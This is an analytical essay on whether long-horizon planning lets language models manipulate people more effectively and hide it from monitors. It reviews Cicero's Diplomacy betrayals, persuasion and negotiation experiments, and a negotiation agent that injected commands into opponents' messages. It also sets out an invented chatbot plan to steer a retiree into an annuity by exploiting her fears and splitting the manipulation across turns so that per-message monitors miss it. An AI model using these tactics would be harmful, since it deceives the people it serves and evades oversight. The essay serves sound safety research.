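# Does long-horizon planning make conversational manipulation more effective and harder to spot?

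## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Conversational manipulation is the use of dialogue to change what someone believes or does by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness. The question is whether a large language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, would manipulate people better if it planned several messages ahead instead of writing the most convincing next reply, and whether it could spread the manipulation over so many messages that none of them looks suspicious. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, a review for the research organisation Forethought, describes experiments in which current models changed people's minds more than expert human persuaders did. Linch finds much less evidence of such persuasive power outside the lab, and the experiments used single conversations of 8 to 15 minutes, which leave little room for a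 long plan.

In an invented example, a retired woman asks her bank's chatbot how savings accounts work. The chatbot explains, then asks what worries her most about money, and she names the cost of a care home. Its second message tells her that many people her age worry about the same thing. Its third suggests that she write down what matters to her before she talks it over with her son. Its fourth describes an annuity, a contract that turns savings into a regular income, notes correctly that the income could go towards care, and links to the application form. A reviewer who saw any one of these messages alone would approve it. But suppose the chatbot had planned to sell her the annuity from the start. It asked about her worries to find a fear it could use to sell the annuity, suggested the list so that she would make up her mind before her son could advise her, and left the heavy charge for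 early withdrawal to the small print. The manipulation is then in the order and purpose of the messages, which a reviewer of single messages cannot see.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion means changing what a target believes or does through communication, by fair or unfair means. The target is the person or model that someone is trying to influence. Manipulation is persuasion that deceives the target or exploits a weakness, and so bypasses the target's judgement. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, also treats manipulation as a kind of persuasion and contrasts it with rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons that the target can weigh. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) draws a similar contrast and adds that manipulation often hides the influencer's intentions.

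Philosophers agree on clear cases of manipulation but disagree about where its boundary lies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into those that treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure. All of them face counterexamples. If manipulation must bypass reasoning entirely, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, then the definition leaves out guilt trips and flattery. If any non-rational influence counts, dressing up for a job interview is manipulation. Trickery covers Iago's lies to Othello but has trouble with a teenager who openly nags for a phone. Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition combines two of the ideas by requiring either deception or playing on a supposed weakness. The definition above follows his. It covers more of the ordinary cases than its rivals but does not explain what its two halves have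 in common. Shlomo Cohen, in a 2025 book, denies that there is a sharp line, and the annuity case gives him some support, since an honest adviser would also ask what worries the customer.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum offer a rival definition of manipulation as hidden influence, which would make the claim that manipulation is hard to spot partly true by definition. It is safer to treat concealment as a separate quantity. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) does this by listing covertness beside incentives, intent and harm. It defines covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. This covers only concealment from the target, and a monitor may miss something that the target notices, or the other way round.

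Deception means causing a false belief on purpose, by a lie, an omission or an evasive answer. "On purpose" is hard to apply to machines. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) avoids taking a view on machine minds by asking whether a system regularly produces false beliefs in a way that serves some outcome other than the truth. It applies this test to several systems, including Cicero, which Meta built to play the board game *Diplomacy*. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "strategic deception" for the narrower set of cases where there is evidence that a system has an objective, represents that misleading someone would advance it, and selects its output for that reason.

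Shi and colleagues distinguish fabrication from omission and from statements that are true but misleadingly framed. All 50 benchmarks they surveyed tested fabrication, but only nine tested omission and three touched on misleading framing. An agent whose messages must each look harmless has good reason to avoid outright lies, so existing tests give the least coverage to the kinds of deception most relevant to the claim about planning. Definitions of deception also differ. The survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) includes a dispute over whether deception must aim at a false belief or can also consist in keeping someone from a true one. On the broader view, the chatbot's silence about withdrawal charges can deceive the bank customer even if she never thinks about them. If the silence leads her to believe that she can take her money out freely, it has deceived her on either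 view.

### Planning agents and the monitors that watch them

A turn is one message by one party. A myopic agent chooses each message only for its immediate effect. A planning agent chooses each message for its effect on later turns, and its horizon is the number of future turns it considers.

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Broaden your SCOPE! Efficient Multi-turn Conversation Planning for LLMs using Semantic Space*, give the distinction a mathematical form. Let s be the conversation so far and a a candidate reply. The reply leads to some continued conversation s′ with probability T(s, a, s′) and earns an immediate reward R(s, a, s′), which might stand for a longer answer from the user or a sale. The agent picks the reply with the highest value of

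Σ T(s, a, s′) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

where the sum runs over all possible continuations. V(s′) is the value of playing on as well as possible from s′, and the discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. With γ at zero only the immediate reward remains, and the agent is myopic.

A planner can't list every continuation of a conversation, so it has to approximate. One method has a second model play the user, tries out many imagined continuations, and keeps the reply that led to the best ones. This is slow. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work that needed 740 seconds of search per reply. Their own system predicts how the meaning of a conversation will shift, without writing out the imagined messages. Developers can also reward a model during training for how whole conversations end, so that it favours far-sighted replies without any search. Or a model may plan in its chain of thought,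 the reasoning it writes for itself before it answers. An overseer can read this reasoning, and can also read the simulated conversations from a search if the operator keeps them. A model that learned its far-sighted habits in training doesn't have to produce either kind of text.

A longer planning horizon can give a system an incentive to manipulate its user. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender system, which cannot get a user addicted in one step but could shift the user's habits over many. If the system is rewarded for the sum of all future clicks, it gains by turning the user into someone who clicks more, but it gains nothing from that change if only the next click counts. They add that a system with too little data or training may never act on this incentive.

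A message-level monitor checks for manipulation by scoring each message alone, while a conversation-level monitor scores the whole exchange so far. A reasoning monitor reads the model's written reasoning as well as its messages. A monitor's false-positive rate is the share of innocent messages or conversations it flags. Without that rate, a claim that a monitor "catches" manipulation means little. In the bank example, a message-level monitor flags nothing. A conversation-level monitor could detect the drift from savings accounts to an annuity, but a well-meaning adviser might produce the same transcript. A reasoning monitor could tell manipulation from honest advice if the chatbot wrote down its aim.

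### Four claims in one

The sentence "planning makes manipulation more effective and harder to spot" contains at least four claims, and each needs a different test.

1. Planning raises influence. The test compares agents that differ only in how far ahead they look, and measures the change in the target.
2. Planning spreads influence over turns. The test looks at where in the conversation a planner does its persuading.
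3. Spreading makes single messages look innocent. The test gives a message-level monitor the same manipulation in concentrated and in spread-out form.
4. A monitor with a wider view recovers what was lost. The test gives those conversations to a conversation-level or reasoning monitor, at the same false-positive rate.

One of these can be true when another is false. An agent that plans ahead may find that a single blunt message works best, and a myopic agent that nags will spread its influence over twenty turns without planning to. Spreading influence out also doesn't guarantee that it goes undetected, because weak signals can add up over a conversation.

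Testing the claim about influence also requires measuring the effect on the target, because counting manipulative messages is not enough. Akbulut and colleagues ran experiments with 10,101 participants. In the conversations about public policy, a model instructed to use manipulative tactics did so in 30.3% of its responses, compared with 8.8% when it had a hidden goal but no such instructions. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how far they moved people's beliefs or actions on those policy questions.

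### When does patience pay?

Suppose an agent's only goal is to get a target's signature. If it asks at once, it succeeds 20% of the time. If it first spends three messages building rapport, the request succeeds 50% of the time, but the target may lose interest and leave after any of those messages.

With a 10% chance of leaving each time, the target is still there for the request with probability 0.9³, or about 73%. The patient plan then succeeds 0.9³ × 0.5 = 36% of the time, well above the 20% for asking at once. With a 30% chance of leaving, it succeeds 0.7³ × 0.5 = 17% of the time, which is worse than asking at once. The two approaches break even when the chance of leaving is about 26%.

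A myopic agent asks at once in both cases, because small talk alone doesn't get a signature. A planning agent with correct estimates would also ask at once when targets are restless, so looking ahead would not hurt it. An agent loses at 30% when it mistakes restless targets for patient ones. Planning therefore helps only if rapport makes the request more likely to succeed, the target stays to hear it, and the agent judges both well enough.

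The patient plan also takes more messages. At a 10% leaving rate, it uses about 3.4 messages per target and yields roughly 0.11 signatures per message, against 0.20 for the blunt request. An agent with an endless supply of strangers therefore does better by asking each of them once, much as spammers do, while the patient plan suits an agent with one valuable target. The friendly messages don't hide the request in this example. A monitor that reads only the request gets the same words whether three friendly messages came before it or none, unless the rapport lets the agent ask in milder terms.

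### Why most of the evidence is indirect

Few experiments vary planning alone. A clean experiment would keep the model, the targets and the number of messages fixed, change only the horizon, and measure manipulation. Chen and colleagues come close to changing only the horizon. They varied how many exchanges ahead their system searched, and deeper search generally earned more reward, levelling off at about four exchanges. But a language model played the user, and the rewards were based on the length of the user's replies and the harmlessness of the conversation. The result shows that looking ahead can help an agent steer a simulated conversation, but not that it helps an agent manipulate a person.

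More often, researchers vary the length of the interaction. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) measured how much persuaders shifted a small model's agreement on a seven-point scale. Average gains were at most 0.23 after one round of persuasion, while the strongest persuader averaged 1.27 over three rounds. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) includes a pilot with one pair of models, in which the share of targets that changed position rose steadily as the turn limit increased from 8 to 64. The pilot was small, with only 15 runs at the 8-turn limit, 20% of which succeeded (confidence interval 7% to 45%).

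Extra turns also help agents that do not plan. In the toy example, suppose the blunt agent asks four times, each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, and the target never leaves. The agent then succeeds 1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59% of the time.

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct warning against inferring planning from persuasive success. In its game, a persuader must get a target to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing some facts about them and withholding others. Revealing everything makes the target choose a different proposal. In the harder version, the persuader cannot see what the target knows or values, and has to ask before deciding what to reveal. Against a bot that responded only to relevant facts, o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025, succeeded in 6% of games and human persuaders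 in 29%. When people played the target in this version, o3 succeeded in 51% of games and human persuaders in 34%, a difference that was not statistically significant. In those games, o3 asked an average of only 0.4 questions about what the target knew or valued, and revealed more than twice as many facts as the human persuaders did.

Moore and colleagues acknowledge that o3's failure against the bot may have other causes, such as limited working memory or a poor fit with a partner that volunteers nothing. Newer models may also plan better. But the human targets in these games often volunteered information that persuaders had to draw out of the bot, so a model could persuade them without the planning needed against the bot.

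## Cicero: a planner that speaks through a language model

Researchers cannot tell from a persuader's success alone whether it planned. This is easier to determine with Cicero, Meta's *Diplomacy* program, because one component plans the moves and another writes the messages. Researchers can look up the plan behind a message, or disconnect the two components and see what changes.

In *Diplomacy*, seven players each command one of the European powers of 1901 and compete for 34 supply centres. Whoever holds 18 of them wins outright. Each turn starts with private talks between pairs of players, then everyone submits orders simultaneously. A unit may hold, move, or support another unit, including another player's. Equal forces block each other, so a player can seldom advance without someone else's support. No agreement is binding, and players are tempted to attack an ally who has left a border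 undefended.

### From a forecast to a message

Cicero begins each plan by predicting what the other players will do. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained a model on webDiplomacy games to imitate human players' moves, given the board and the conversation. Imitation alone left the model easy to mislead. In one test position, the model, playing England, gave a 94% chance to sending an army to Norway. After Russia thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, which England had not agreed to do, the model gave Belgium an 85% chance. In human games such thanks usually follow a real agreement, and the model had probably learned to link the thanks to the move without learning that the agreement causes both.

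The planning algorithm, piKL, corrects for this by weighing what people usually do against what would pay. It assumes that each player i chooses a policy π_i, meaning a probability for every possible move, that maximises

u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ D_KL(π_i ‖ τ_i).

Here u_i is the player's expected score given the policies π_−i of everyone else, τ_i is the imitation model's forecast, and D_KL measures how far the policy departs from that forecast. λ sets how heavily that departure is penalized. If the others' play is fixed, the best policy chooses each move a with probability proportional to τ_i(a) × exp(Q_i(a)/λ), where Q_i(a) is the expected score from that move.

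Suppose England has promised to withdraw a fleet. The imitation model gives 90% to withdrawing and 10% to attacking, but an attack would add 0.05 to England's expected share of the final score. Under the formula, the chance of an attack is about 12% with λ at 0.3 and about 94% with λ at 0.01. Because it is unclear how opportunistic a given player is, Cicero uses a range of λ values from 0.001 to 0.3. It has no separate lie detector. A promise raises the predicted chance that a player will do what they promised, and the expected gain from breaking the promise lowers it.

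Cicero then picks its own move by choosing the one with the highest expected score, after adding a small bonus for moves that fit what it has said. The scores come from a value model that predicts the final result from a position. Meta trained this model through self-play without any messages.

The chosen move becomes half of an "intent", a pair of planned actions, one for Cicero and one for the player it is writing to. Cicero considers the moves that player might plausibly make and picks the one that would help Cicero most. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters, small by current standards, then turns the intent into a message. If the intent is for Cicero to enter Bulgaria with the other player's support, the message might ask for that support.

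To teach the language model this link, the designers had to label millions of old messages with the moves they referred to. The moves players made were poor labels, because players lie and change their minds. So the designers trained a second model to guess the moves from the text, and used its guesses as labels. They left the 5% of turns that looked most deceptive out of its training data, counting a turn as suspicious if it made a later complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" more likely.

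Each message must pass several filters before Cicero sends it. Sixteen classifiers check for nonsense, and in live games they rejected 53% of drafts. A correspondence filter drops drafts that make Cicero's planned move seem less likely. The value filter is meant to stop Cicero from giving away its plans. It estimates how each draft would change the recipient's moves and how that would affect Cicero's score. When eight drafts differ enough, which the designers expected about 15% of the time, it removes the worst three. A message that tells a neighbour where Cicero is about to attack would rank poorly.

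Cicero chooses its moves using a value model that accounts for the rest of the game, but it considers a message only for its effect on the current turn's moves. Intents include some moves for later turns, but an imitation model fills those in without planning. Bakhtin and colleagues say that Cicero did not model how its messages might affect its relationships over a game. This design cannot plan the bank chatbot's slow approach to the annuity, in which early messages only prepare for later ones.

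### How a sincere promise becomes a betrayal

Cicero recomputes its intent whenever it sends or receives a message, and it plays the latest intent at the end of the turn. In fast games, it sometimes reused an intent for several messages if no reply had come in.

In the designers' example, Cicero, playing France, is stuck in a fight with England and proposes a truce. If England accepts, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England's fleet will withdraw, and plans to pull back its own. If England's reply is hostile, Cicero plans to attack Edinburgh.

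To continue the example with invented numbers, England could accept, and Cicero could write that its fleet will pull back. Pulling back is then worth 0.200 of the final score and attacking 0.195, so the message matches the plan. Germany then offers to join an attack on England, which raises the value of attacking to 0.215. The bonus for consistency is λ log τ(a), and the designers set λ at 0.003 for Cicero's own move. If the imitation model gives 90% to the promised withdrawal and 10% to an attack, the bonus favors withdrawal by 0.003 × ln(0.9/0.1), or about 0.007. Cicero still attacks, because attacking raises its expected score by 0.015.

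Cicero has betrayed England, though it wasn't lying when it made its promise. It can still deceive England by omission, because nothing in its design prompts it to say that the plan has changed. The component that determines when Cicero writes doesn't receive the intents as input, and if the language model did draft a warning, the value filter would tend to remove it.

### Did Cicero plan its deceptions?

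Between August and October 2022, Meta entered Cicero in 40 games of an online league with five-minute negotiation periods, without telling the other players that one of them was a program. Cicero sent 5,277 messages, averaged 25.8% of the score against 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. The designers wrote that they achieved this while keeping Cicero "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to.

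Park and colleagues went through the logs and called Cicero an expert liar. Their main example comes from a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. Cicero then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception, arguing that Cicero cannot simply have changed its mind, because it had already made the plan with Germany when it made the promise to England.

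The order of events is weaker evidence than it looks. Cicero replans after every message, so it could have had an attack planned when it wrote to Germany, switched to keeping the peace by the time it wrote to England, and switched back to attacking after Germany's next message. In these fast games, a separate machine also handled each conversation, and its information about the other conversations could be slightly out of date.

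Cicero's intent may also have been to attack all along. The language model would then have written to England from a hostile plan, and people with such plans rarely announce them, a difficulty the designers themselves noted. A model trained to write as people do may well write something reassuring, and an intent barely constrains a promise about what Cicero would do if somebody else invaded. The correspondence filter might not have caught the message, because it missed about a third of the mismatches in a test that contained only 20 of them. The value filter would have favoured any draft that kept England from defending itself.

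Neither explanation requires a plan to build a false alliance and exploit it later. No part of Cicero scores a message for the trust it will earn on future turns. The conversation does carry over between turns, though. If Cicero and Germany have agreed on an attack, the imitation model receives that agreement as input again on the next turn and gives the attack a higher probability. A scheme can therefore continue for several turns because the chat records it.

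Park and colleagues have a good case that Cicero was deceptive under their definition, which requires only a regular pattern of false beliefs that serves some goal other than truth. But the messages can't show that the deception was "premeditated". That would require knowing the intent behind the message to England. If Cicero already intended to attack, the reassurance was at least misleading when Cicero sent it. The designers' side also overstates its case. Park and colleagues quote one designer as saying that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab" its allies, but the planner only applies a penalty for breaking a promise, and the penalty is rather small.

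Two other examples from the logs are weaker evidence about planning. After a ten-minute outage, Cicero said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Intents contain only moves, so the planner had no part in this. The language model had learned to talk about a personal life from its training data, and the designers had blocked about a hundred words and phrases to limit such inventions. In another game, Cicero, playing Austria, attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement and said it had expected Russia to strike first. The language model receives the planned moves but not the forecasts behind them, so it gave a plausible human excuse rather than reporting the planner's reasons.

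### Tactics or talk?

The league results show that the whole system played well, but not how much the messages contributed. Bakhtin and colleagues did compare the orders Cicero played with those it would have given before any talk. Negotiation raised the number of supported moves Cicero successfully coordinated with other players from about 2.1 to 2.6 per game. The human players coordinated 3.5.

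The designers also ran simulated games with parts of Cicero switched off. A version that sent no messages and ignored those it received scored 10.5% against six copies of Cicero, below the even share of 14.3%, so communication helped. Against six programs that only imitated people, Cicero scored 32.0% when it could talk and 13.7% when it was silent, but those opponents were easy to exploit. Sending about four times as many messages raised the score to 50.4%, and the designers found no sign that the content of the messages mattered.

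One of these simulations comes close to comparing planned with unplanned talk. Cicero still planned its moves, but the designers removed the intents, so the language model wrote messages without seeing the plan. Tying messages to the plan brought no measurable advantage against these opponents. Cicero scored 35.5% without intents and 32.0% with them against the imitators, and 14.5% without and 14.3% with them against other Ciceros. The comparison isn't clean, because the version without intents also ran without filters and could send more messages. And expert players had rated messages written from an intent as better.

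Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), working outside Meta, studied the question in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. They first had Cicero play 180 games against itself. In every game, three of the seven copies could send messages and four could not. The three wrote normally in 60 games. In another 60, only their messages about game actions went through, and in the last 60, each message was a random one from an old game.

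Messages about actions did best, but they added only 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), so their effect might be zero. Playing as France, the strongest country, instead of Russia, a middling one, added 2.8 centres (2.0 to 3.6), about 14 times as much. The baseline was random messages rather than silence. Every listener was also a Cicero, whose planner discounts messages that don't suit its interests, so people might respond more.

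Wongkamjan and colleagues therefore ran 24 games. Two to four humans played in each, Cicero took the remaining places, and negotiation periods lasted ten minutes. Before each round of talks, the human players entered the moves they planned. They also marked every message they sent as true, false or neutral, and every message they received as true or false. Cicero won 20 of the games. It held 99 of the 168 places, so it would have won about 14 if all players had been equally good.

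One can measure persuasion by comparing the moves players first intended with the moves they made. An attempt at persuasion succeeds if the recipient makes a suggested move that was not in their original plan. A broken commitment is a move that a player agreed to make and then did not. A program that translated messages into game actions counted the successful attempts and the broken commitments.

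| Sender and recipient | Broken commitments, share of messages | Successful persuasion, share of attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cicero to human | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |
| Human to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Human to human | 1.5% | 21.1% |

People persuaded each other about twice as often as Cicero persuaded them, although people and Cicero each attempted persuasion in about 8% of their messages. Distrust of machines may explain part of the gap. The players knew that some opponents were bots and became good at telling which. Their F-score, which combines the share of bots found with the share of accusations that were correct, rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end of the game. Even first-time players reached 0.77. In Meta's league, by contrast, no message during play suggested that anyone had noticed the bot. Nobody had warned those players that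 there was a bot in their game, and they had half as long to talk.

The human players were not very good at telling who was lying. They marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies and only 7.1% of those from other people, although Cicero broke fewer commitments. Of the 162 messages from other people that they marked, five were lies. The players also lied more to Cicero. They admitted to 273 lies to Cicero and 45 to one another, about 5% and 2% of the messages they sent to each.

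The figures for broken commitments are rough. In a check against expert judgement, only about half of the cases the program flagged were real (a precision of 0.51), and it found 71% of the real cases. The program also checks only single moves, so it misses false agreements to an alliance, though checking players' incentives might catch some of them. Cicero's low rate therefore suggests that it kept most of its specific promises, but doesn't show whether it built false alliances.

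Despite these reservations, the evidence still suggests that Cicero won more through tactics than through talk, and that its messages were better at coordinating moves than at changing people's minds.

### General language models since 2025

General language models can now play full *Diplomacy* without a separate planner. Their results so far don't change the verdict on Cicero, but they leave open whether a newer model could win by talking. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) gave off-the-shelf models a written description of the board, a list of legal moves and a private diary. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. The score combined years survived, supply centres held and a bonus for winning early. OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2, just ahead of Moonshot's Kimi-K2 with 40.6. The lowest score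 was 29.4.

Duffy and colleagues then ran the same contest for o3 and Kimi-K2 without messages. o3's lead grew to 3.1 points (p = 0.021), from 0.65 (p = 0.79) when the models could talk. So the better tactician gained less from its skill when the models could negotiate. With messages, o3 had stayed on unusually good terms with its neighbours even as its army grew, and the researchers suspect that this made it reluctant to take their territory. With 20 games per model and only one country tested, the difference could also be due to chance. Either way, the result gives no sign that o3 turned its good relations into extra victories.

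In a sample of eight games per model, these models broke between 35% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51% (Kimi-K2) of their promises. These figures can't be compared with Cicero's 0.76%, which is a share of all messages, not of promises. Not every broken promise was a betrayal, since the count included failures to act, and in the main benchmark the game rejected 6 to 14% of the models' orders as invalid. Promises to support another player's unit or join an attack failed most often, at 60 to 78%, and these are also the hardest to carry out correctly.

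In a separate, direct test of persuasion, a model played Turkey, which every other country regarded as an enemy, and had one round of negotiation to improve relations. Lies and sincere apologies worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A fake administrator's command telling the recipient it had to obey succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 11% for lies. The targets were all copies of one small model, Mistral-Small, and a single round leaves no room for a long plan.

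In his launch post for the technology publication Every, Duffy described o3 as scheming against and manipulating the other models, and Anthropic's Claude as often choosing peace over victory. These impressions suggest that models differ in character, but they don't show that scheming made o3 successful. Another system, *DipLLM* (2025), did face Cicero, but only in games without messages, which tested only tactics.

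Some evidence suggests that a better talker would gain more from negotiating. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label messages from human games with eight tactics, such as discussing moves, building rapport and apologising. Players who used any of these tactics more often tended to gain more supply centres that year, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.24. Eventual winners also used the tactics more often than losers who held the same number of centres. It is unclear whether the tactics caused these gains, since a player with a promising position may find more people willing to talk. Li and colleagues also found that language models negotiate differently from people, though further training on human games brought them closer.

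Newer models have played a different strategy game, in which two players can message each other freely but cannot see the whole map. In *Age of LLM* (2026), 28% of the messages that losing players sent near the end were bluffs about threats they could not carry out. The models announced only 14% of their missile silos but 41% of their tanks, which looks like concealment but could partly be forgetfulness. The top model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, lost none of its matches, but it played only seven. The researchers attributed its success to consistent play.

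## Planning learned from whole conversations: negotiation and persuasion agents

Cicero planned its moves, but no part of it scored a message for its effect on later turns. An agent trained on the results of whole conversations can learn which early messages tend to lead to a deal, a sale or a donation.

### A conversation as a decision problem

The usual framework is the Markov decision process, a model of an agent that acts repeatedly while its situation changes. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda, 2026) applies it to a chatbot that asks for donations to Save the Children. The state s_t is the conversation up to turn t and an estimate of the listener's personality. The action a_t is one of 27 strategies, such as an appeal to logic or to the charity's credibility, and the system then looks for a sentence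 that carries it out. In most other work, the action is the message itself. The reward r_t rises with the listener's agreement and the size of the gift, and falls if the listener changes their mind. A conversation lasts up to ten turns.

A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

J(π) = E[r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + … + γ^T r_T],

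where T is the last turn and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. This is the earlier one-step formula written out for the whole conversation. If γ is 0, every term after r_0 vanishes and the agent is myopic.

Many negotiation and persuasion tasks give a single reward R at the end, on turn T. The value of a message at turn t is then γ^(T−t) × E[R]. If the discount factor γ is 0, this value is zero for every message before the last, so a myopic agent has no reason to prefer one opening to another.

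Between the extremes, a higher γ makes the agent more willing to wait for a reward. In the earlier signature example, three messages of rapport raised the success rate with patient targets from 20% to 36%. Because the signature then comes three messages later, building rapport first is worth 0.36γ³, compared with 0.20 for asking at once. The agent therefore builds rapport first only if γ is above about 0.82. At a γ of 0.95 that plan is worth 0.31, and at 0.8 it is worth 0.18.

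### Simulating the rest of a negotiation

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) describes an early planner of this kind, built at Facebook, now Meta. In the game it plays, two players divide a handful of books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, which add up to 10 points, and both score zero if they fail to agree. The researchers first trained a small neural network to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. It wrote fluent English but compromised too readily.

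They then tried two remedies. One was reinforcement learning, which trained the network on its final scores from negotiations with a fixed copy of itself (γ = 0.95). The other, "dialogue rollouts", left the network unchanged but added a search before each message. The network drafted ten candidate messages, simulated five complete continuations of the negotiation for each, and sent the candidate with the best average score.

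| Agent | Score against the imitation model | Score against people | Deals reached with people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| Rollouts | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% |

The comparison between imitation and rollouts is unusually clean because both use the same trained network and differ only in search. Rollouts added 1.9 points against the simulated partner but only 0.5 against people. Using both methods together added 2.9 points against the simulated partner but nothing against people.

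When the combined agent closed a deal with a person, it averaged 8.0 points to the person's 7.1. But it often just rephrased the same demand, and many people preferred to leave with nothing. The simulated partner reached a deal with it 94% of the time, so neither the practice nor the search prepared the agent for people who lose patience and walk away.

Lewis and colleagues also reported that their agents had learned to deceive. In their example, the agent valued only the two hats, at five points each. It opened by offering the ball in exchange for everything else, including four books worthless to it. The person refused, saying the ball would bring them nothing, though it was worth two points to them. The agent then asked for only the hats, giving up the books as if this were a concession, and scored the full 10 points.

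Lewis and colleagues found "numerous" such cases but gave no count, and did not say how often the imitation-only agent did the same. Asking for too much and then backing down is also an ordinary way to haggle. The search can arrive at this tactic without modeling what the other player believes, as long as simulated negotiations with a greedy opening end well more often than those without one.

More recent work gives better evidence that rewarding a model for results can make it dishonest. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) trained language models to bargain for their own gain as buyers or sellers. In both roles the models became better bargainers and less honest, although nothing in the reward favoured deception. An ordinary language model acting as judge could detect the deception.

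Two other projects rewarded economic results. The agent in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) had 30 billion parameters and moved from naive bargaining to persuasion during training. By the end, it extracted more than twice the surplus, or gain from trade, that much larger models did. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a seller dealing with several buyers at once learned to probe them for information and to anchor prices. Probing gathers information for later turns, so it suggests some planning, though an honest seller would probe too.

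### Preparation and warmth

An agent can also plan before the talks begin. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition run from MIT in which 253 participants wrote instructions for negotiating agents. All the agents used the same small model, GPT-4o-mini. They negotiated with each other about 120,000 times, over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease or a job offer.

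The overall winner told its agent to reason in writing before negotiating. The agent had to set its goals and walk-away price, consider what the other side might want, and compare possible strategies. It also had to keep this analysis from its opponent. The agent reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for the value it claimed, the 99th for the total value the two sides created, and the 97th for the impression it left on its opponents.

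These figures fit the idea that planning helps, but they come from a single entry, which won because of them, and nobody tested the same instructions without the preparation. The agent that claimed the most value used a cruder method. It slipped commands into its messages that made opposing models reveal their bargaining positions, which would not work on a person. Opponents rated this agent among the worst 4% to deal with.

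Vaccaro and colleagues had a language model score every entry's instructions for how much they stressed friendliness and empathy. Warmer agents reached more deals. In the lease and job negotiations, where both sides could gain by trading concessions, they also earned more points overall. When they reached a deal, though, they claimed less of its value than colder agents did. Warmth helped by keeping the other side from walking away, which Lewis and colleagues' hard bargainer failed to do. But an agent can be warm in every message without any plan. Each pair also met only once per negotiation, so Vaccaro and colleagues could not test whether goodwill from one meeting helps in the next.

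### Which message earned the result?

An agent rewarded only at the end of a conversation can't tell which of its messages earned the reward. Suppose a salesperson asks a good question, tells a dull story, makes an offer and gets a yes. The training method of Lewis and colleagues credits each word with the final score minus a running average, and reduces that credit the further the word is from the end. The dull story therefore gets more credit than the good question. Such errors tend to average out over thousands of conversations, but needing that many makes learning slow.

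*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) also rewards an agent for shifting the target's belief during the conversation. The target is a language model, Qwen3-14B, playing a character with a hidden reason to resist, such as a firm conviction or a dislike of pressure. After each of the target's replies, the researchers copy the conversation and ask the target three yes-or-no questions in the copy, so the answers never enter the real conversation. They ask whether the persuader understands the target's worries, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether the target is more open to the proposal than before.

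For each question, the researchers take the probability that the model gives to "yes" and subtract the probability it gives to "no". The average over the three questions is the belief B_t, which runs from −1 to 1. The reward for a turn is

r_t = (B_t − B_{t−1}) / 2.

These rewards add up to (B_T − B_0)/2 over a conversation of any length, so an agent cannot earn more by prolonging it. Training multiplies the belief rewards by a weight λ and adds them to a final reward of 3 points for full acceptance, 1 for conditional acceptance, −1 for no decision and −3 for rejection. Another model's rating of the persuader's strategy adds or subtracts up to 2 points from that final reward.

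In one test conversation, a lab manager had to persuade a senior scientist to have a result replicated before submitting it for publication. The manager first asked why the scientist was concerned, then presented the extra steps as a matter of credibility. The belief score stayed close to −1. The manager then gained 0.716 by proposing a concrete 30-day plan and another 0.242 by handing the decision back to the scientist, who accepted on the next turn.

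Liu and colleagues credit each message with later shifts in belief as well as its own. An opening question like this one would get credit for the entire rise, before the method subtracts an average, so the agent can learn to ask questions whose effect comes two turns later. If training credited each message only with its own shift, the opening question would get no credit, and the same belief reward would train a myopic agent.

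The trained persuader had only four billion parameters. With λ at 0.5, it won full acceptance in 52.5% of 120 new scenarios, compared with 35.8% for the best version trained on the final reward alone. The same model reached 5.0% before training, and Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of the models without this training, reached 25.8%.

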